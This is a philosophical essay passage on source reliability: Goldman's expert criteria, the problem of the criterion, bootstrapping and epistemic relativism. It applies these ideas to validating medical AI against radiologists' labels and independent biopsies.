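P(Y agrees with X, given that X is right) / P(Y agrees with X, given that X is wrong)

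| Doctor Y | Agrees if X is right | Agrees if X is wrong | Ratio | Patient's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies X four times in five, whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Independent and as accurate as X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Goldman concludes that a thousand followers who repeat their leader's view add no evidence for it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose their leaders well. If a student copies one of two surgeons because she has watched both operate, her choice gives a patient some evidence about which surgeon is better, even though she knows nothing about the patient's lump.

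Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises the more serious difficulty that novices need expertise to apply Goldman's criteria. Scientists have to rely on one another's work, and the right amount of reliance differs from field to field. When someone dismisses the consensus on climate change as groupthink, only a person who knows the field well can judge whether the scientists depend on one another too much. Levy thinks people can use the criteria to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. The criteria rarely help people who have no idea whom to trust, or who already trust the wrong people.

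A past record is the most promising neutral way to rank sources, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today could only guess whether that is true, but ordinary people in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking at the sky that day. If someone makes many such statements that turn out to be true, a novice can infer that this person has some special knowledge or method. The premise that checking a judge takes as much knowledge as the judge has is therefore false for claims of this kind.

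Levy's worry has less force here, though a novice can still misread a record. A perfect record shows little if the questions were easy, as when a fortune-teller predicts every evening that the sun will rise. The novice can check how hard the questions are by asking other people to answer them in advance. If ten unrelated yes-or-no questions split her neighbours evenly, a guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. She also needs the whole record, because a swindler can send each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to a different person, and one of them will see only correct predictions. Publishing all the predictions beforehand prevents this trick, and a novice can insist on it without understanding how the predictor works.

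Some claims never become obvious to outsiders, who have to check them indirectly. Suppose later events have confirmed a pathologist's diagnoses many times. A hospital can then use her diagnoses to test an AI on cases where no outsider could see the answer. But the test then has to be justified by the pathologist's methods, and a sceptic can ask what supports those.

### Can a source vouch for itself?

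Philosophers call the sceptic's challenge the problem of the criterion. It goes back to the ancient followers of Pyrrho, who recommended suspending judgement:

1. Nobody is justified in calling a source reliable without evidence that it is.
2. That evidence has to come from the same source or from another one.
3. If it comes from the same source, the argument is circular. If it comes from another, that source needs evidence too.
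4. The search for evidence therefore goes on forever, returns to a source already used, or stops at a source that has no evidence behind it.
5. None of these outcomes justifies anything, so nobody is justified in calling any source reliable.

In 1973, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm divided the problem into two questions, what we know and how we tell that we know it. Sceptics say we can't answer either without first answering the other. "Methodists" start with a rule for recognizing knowledge, while "particularists" start with clear cases of knowledge and look for rules that fit them. Chisholm was a particularist, but as Kusch (2016) notes in *Epistemic Relativism, Scepticism, Pluralism*, he admitted that he could not defend this choice without begging the question. Researchers who grade an AI against biopsies are particularists in practice, because they assume they know which patients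 had cancer and use those cases to decide which judges to trust.

William Alston, writing about epistemic circularity in 1986, argued that we can't avoid it even for the senses. Someone who wants to check what she saw has to use her senses again, whether she looks a second time, touches the object or listens to somebody else's report. Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, explains that Alston still thought the senses deserve more trust than crystal balls, because perception is an established social practice that seldom contradicts itself on a large scale, supports itself to a significant degree and fits with our other ways of finding things out. Circular arguments can therefore differ in value. Checking sight by touch is circular, but it can still reveal an error, as when someone reaches for a cup she sees and her hand closes on empty air.

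Reliabilists, who say that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, can reject the first premise as it applies to ordinary beliefs. A child can learn from her eyes that it is raining long before she has any evidence that eyes are reliable. This stops the regress, but Jonathan Vogel argued in 2000 that it seems to make reliability far too easy to establish. His example involves a driver who has never checked her petrol gauge:

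1. The gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full.
2. She can also see that the gauge reads "full".
3. She concludes that the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same on fifty trips and gives the gauge a score of fifty out of fifty.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

This is known as bootstrapping. Each step looks acceptable to a reliabilist if the gauge works, but the driver has learned nothing about its accuracy, because a gauge stuck on "full" would have got the same score. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any other theory faces the same problem if it allows a source to give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

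A natural explanation is that the gauge could not have failed her test. The reading was certain to match her belief whether the gauge worked or not, so the ratio used for the two doctors is 1, and fifty such matches are no more evidence than one. The driver could do better at a petrol station, with a test that requires her to trust her eyes and the pump but not the gauge. If the gauge on her 50-litre tank reads half full but the pump puts in 45 litres, the gauge is wrong.

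### Experts who validate the AI that corrects them

Hospitals can make the driver's mistake without noticing. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans as showing a tumour or not, and 80 labels are wrong. Twenty of these are slips. The other 60 are scans showing a kind of tumour that the whole profession has learned to read as harmless. An AI trained on similar labels repeats those 60 errors, avoids the slips and makes 10 mistakes of its own. The hospital validates the AI against the radiologists' labels, then uses the AI to correct those labels. The radiologists review every disagreement and get each one right. The developer then trains a new version on the corrected labels.

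| Stage | Labels that are correct | AI agrees with labels | AI is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First validation | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| Radiologists correct their slips | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| New version of the AI | 94% | 100% | 94% |

The process is useful because it removes the slips and the AI's own mistakes. But even when agreement reaches 100%, both sides still miss the same 60 tumours, and further rounds won't reveal them.

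Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. A second panel from the same medical schools would also call those tumours harmless, and so would a second AI trained on the same labels. Goldman's point about followers implies that a new check is worth having only if it is less likely to endorse the AI's verdict when that verdict is wrong than when it is right. For this kind of tumour, the second panel is equally likely to endorse "harmless" either way, so its agreement adds no evidence. If a biopsy confirms "harmless" in 98% of harmless cases but only 5% of tumours, it is almost 20 times as likely to endorse that verdict when it is right as when it is wrong.

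Biopsies of a random sample of patients would therefore reveal the problem, but only if the check stays independent. If pathologists read the AI's verdict before they examine the tissue, they may go along with its mistakes. If they then confirmed "harmless" in 60% of tumours instead of 5%, the ratio would fall from nearly 20 to about 1.6. Having pathologists record their own verdicts before they see the AI's prevents this.

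An expert who knows the AI's verdict can still be a useful check if she examines it critically. Goldman describes someone who listens to another expert's reasons, thinks of objections the other never considered, and agrees only after answering them. The listener's agreement counts as evidence because she might have found a fatal objection. A hospital can measure how well its radiologists check the AI by planting known errors among its verdicts and counting how many they catch.

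Every check of a source's reliability is circular at some point. Pathologists, for example, rely on their eyes and memories, and they learned their methods from earlier pathologists. A sceptic who rejects eyesight, memory and inherited methods will reject any evidence that an AI is reliable, but must also reject the evidence that pathologists are, so this doubt gives no reason to prefer the pathologists. A comparison needs only standards that don't favour either side. A fault in the standard is a problem when it helps one side more than the other, as when an answer key contains the misconceptions of the people who wrote it.

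### The argument for relativism

The sceptic concludes that no standard is justified. An epistemic relativist concludes instead that each standard is justified only for the people who hold it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, an opponent of relativism, breaks the view down into three claims, which Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* sets out:

- There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies.
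- When people say that evidence justifies a belief, they can be right only if they mean that it does so according to the system of standards they accept.
- There are many fundamentally different systems, and none is more correct than the others.

On this view, "the AI is a better source than doctors" can be true by the standards of a hospital's statisticians, but someone with other standards can reject it without being mistaken.

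In 1979, Richard Rorty illustrated the problem with the dispute over whether the earth moves around the sun. Galileo relied on his telescope, which showed moons circling Jupiter and so proved that not everything revolved around the earth. Cardinal Bellarmine relied on Scripture. In Rorty's account, they disagreed about what counted as evidence as well as about the planets. Each man would regard a rule that put the other's source first as unfair. Rorty concluded that each was justified within his own system, and that there was no higher standpoint from which to choose between them.

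Howard Sankey, who isn't a relativist, thinks the best argument for relativism adapts the problem of the criterion:

1. Any attempt to justify a standard leads to an endless regress, a circle or an arbitrary stopping point.
2. So no standard is better justified than any other.
3. Beliefs can still be justified by the standards that a community actually uses.
4. So justification is always relative to a community's standards.

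If all standards equally lack justification, it is hard to see how they can justify beliefs, so scepticism seems at least as good a conclusion as relativism. Kusch suggests that a relativist can reply that we plainly know many things, and that we should give up the demand for absolute justification because it implies that we don't. But he acknowledges that other theories of knowledge relax this demand without accepting relativism, and that the relativist would have to refute them one by one.

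Carter (2018), in *Archimedean Metanorms*, rebuilds Rorty's argument in a stronger form before criticizing it. The usual version is that Galileo and Bellarmine shared no neutral standard for choosing between their standards. That is false, since both would have accepted the rule that any statement follows from itself. The trouble is that such a rule is useless for settling anything. What they lacked, if Rorty is right, was a standard that was both neutral and able to favour one side. Carter calls this an Archimedean metanorm, after Archimedes' boast that he could move the earth if he had a fulcrum. The argument becomes:

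1. The dispute has a non-relative resolution only if the two sides have an Archimedean metanorm available.
2. Galileo and Bellarmine had none available.
3. So their dispute has no non-relative resolution.
4. So epistemic relativism is true.

Carter finds it hard to say what "able to favour one side" means. It can't mean that the two people would agree if they used the standard, because they might fail to agree just from tiredness. It is also unclear what they would have to do to find such a standard. They might share one without noticing, or notice it and have no idea how to use it. And if they never find one, a correct standard may still exist, because their existing beliefs may prevent them from seeing it.

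The last step of the argument also needs an extra premise, which Steven Hales supplies by elimination. When two sides are deadlocked, they can keep arguing, compromise, look for an ambiguity, become sceptics or accept relativism, and he thinks relativism is the most satisfactory choice. Carter objects that a belief can end a quarrel without being true. The two sides could also suspend judgement about the disputed question alone, which is much less drastic than doubting everything.

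### Replies to the relativist

One old reply is that relativism undermines itself. If the case for relativism is absolutely justified, there is at least one absolute fact about justification, so relativism is false. If it is justified only by the relativist's standards, people with other standards can ignore it. Boghossian also argues that relativism is incoherent when stated as his three claims. Crispin Wright answers that the second claim misdescribes the view, because a relativist can hold that "this evidence justifies that belief" is itself only relatively true. A relativist could also try to persuade opponents using standards they already accept. The charge of incoherence is serious, but it doesn't clearly succeed.

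A related question is how a relativist can go on trusting her own standards. Kusch answers that the relativist has two perspectives. When she forms beliefs, she uses the standards that seem right to her. When she reflects on those standards, she sees that they came from her upbringing and that another upbringing would have given her different ones. Kusch accepts that the two perspectives can lead to different verdicts on the same question, and thinks it is too much to require that they always agree.

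Sankey's own reply is particularist. He proposes that we start from things we clearly know and use them to test competing standards. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa consulted a poison oracle. They fed poison to a chicken while asking a yes-or-no question, and took the answer from whether the chicken lived or died. Sankey suggests testing the oracle on questions we can answer independently, such as tomorrow's weather, and expects it to do badly.

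Kusch objects that people with different standards would design the test differently. They could choose different questions, require a different number of trials, or worry more about false alarms than about misses. The Azande also use the oracle to settle quarrels. A man who feels slighted accuses his neighbour of witchcraft, the oracle confirms it, and the neighbour makes amends. The Azande may therefore call the oracle reliable even if its weather forecasts are no better than chance.

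Kusch is right that no test is free of such choices, but they affect the ranking only when each source does better than the other on some measure. If one judge has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than another, its errors do less harm however common the disease is and however we weigh misses against false alarms, so everyone who wants fewer errors will rank the two the same way. The oracle's success at making peace is compatible with a low score for its forecasts, because these are different tasks.

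Boghossian also points out that people whose standards seem very different often share most of them. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible and trusted them about everyday things. The historical record, which Kusch summarizes although he is defending relativism, makes Bellarmine's standards look even less alien. In 1611, Bellarmine wrote that he had looked through a telescope and seen marvellous things concerning the moon and Venus, and he asked the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome for their opinion. In 1615, he wrote that if there were a true demonstration that the earth circled the sun, one would have to be very cautious in explaining passages of Scripture that seemed to say otherwise.

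The Jesuits confirmed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon. This was impossible in Ptolemy's system, in which Venus always stays between the earth and the sun. The phases also fit Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, so they didn't settle which system was right. But the evidence ruled out one of the three main theories by standards that both sides accepted, and nobody had to settle the authority of Scripture first.

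Kusch offers Alston himself as a better example of a rival system. Alston was a distinguished epistemologist who accepted science and also held that people can be justified in believing that God has spoken to them. Kusch doesn't share this standard but can't refute it without begging the question. Boghossian would say that we are entitled to use our own system until we meet a rival whose actual achievements are impressive enough to make us doubt ours. Kusch replies that meeting Alston gives him reason to doubt that his own standards are uniquely correct, but not to abandon them. That is a fair point about religious experience, but Boghossian's requirement is easy to apply to predictions, where it amounts to asking for a track record.

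### What would relativism prove about AI?

If relativism rules out ranking an AI above doctors, it also rules out ranking doctors above people with no medical training. Anyone who uses it against only the first ranking has to explain why it doesn't apply to the second. Most relativists would allow both. They would say that doctors outrank laypeople by the standards of modern medicine, and that an AI could outrank doctors by the same standards.

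Relativism also comes in milder forms that are compatible with ranking. Stich, in *Epistemic relativism*, calls an account of good reasoning relativistic if its assessments of a system of reasoning depend on facts about the people who use it. Reliabilism is relativistic in this sense, because a method that works well in one environment can fail in another. Stich adds that a method can undermine its own success by changing its environment. A fraud detector, for example, may lead criminals to adopt tricks it can't detect. But for given people in a given setting, reliabilism usually still ranks one method above another.

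People with very different beliefs can also rank sources if they share one standard. Suppose a traditional healer and the developer of a medical AI disagree about what causes fevers. Both agree that a good judge should be able to predict which patients will be well within a week, and anyone in the village can see who is well. The healer and the AI each make predictions for the same 400 patients. The healer is right about 260 and the AI about 340, so the AI is the better predictor by a standard that the healer accepts. This standard is neutral between the two sides but can still favour one of them, as Carter's metanorm is supposed to. The healer and the developer can use it even if Carter is right that nobody can define such standards in general.

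They need only a shared interest in who will recover and the ability to see who does, so they don't need a perfectly neutral standpoint either. They also assume that a good record will continue. Nobody can prove this without relying on past experience, but both of them already assume it whenever they choose a remedy because it worked before.

This reply fails when the two sides agree on too little. If the AI predicts better for children and the healer for adults, people who care about different patients can rank them differently. If one side wants a ritual to reconcile a family rather than to forecast an illness, accurate forecasts are irrelevant. In many disputes in law and ethics, no later event would settle who was right in a way both sides would accept.

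A shared interest in predictions may also leave the deeper disagreement unresolved. In his letter of 1615, Bellarmine distinguished between showing that a theory fits the appearances and showing that it is true. He could have admitted that Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions perfectly and still denied that the earth moved. The healer can likewise accept that the AI knows better than he does who will recover, and still believe that the fever is a punishment for breaking a taboo. To show that he is wrong about the cause, the developer would need a further standard, such as that successful prediction is evidence of the true cause, and the healer may not accept it.
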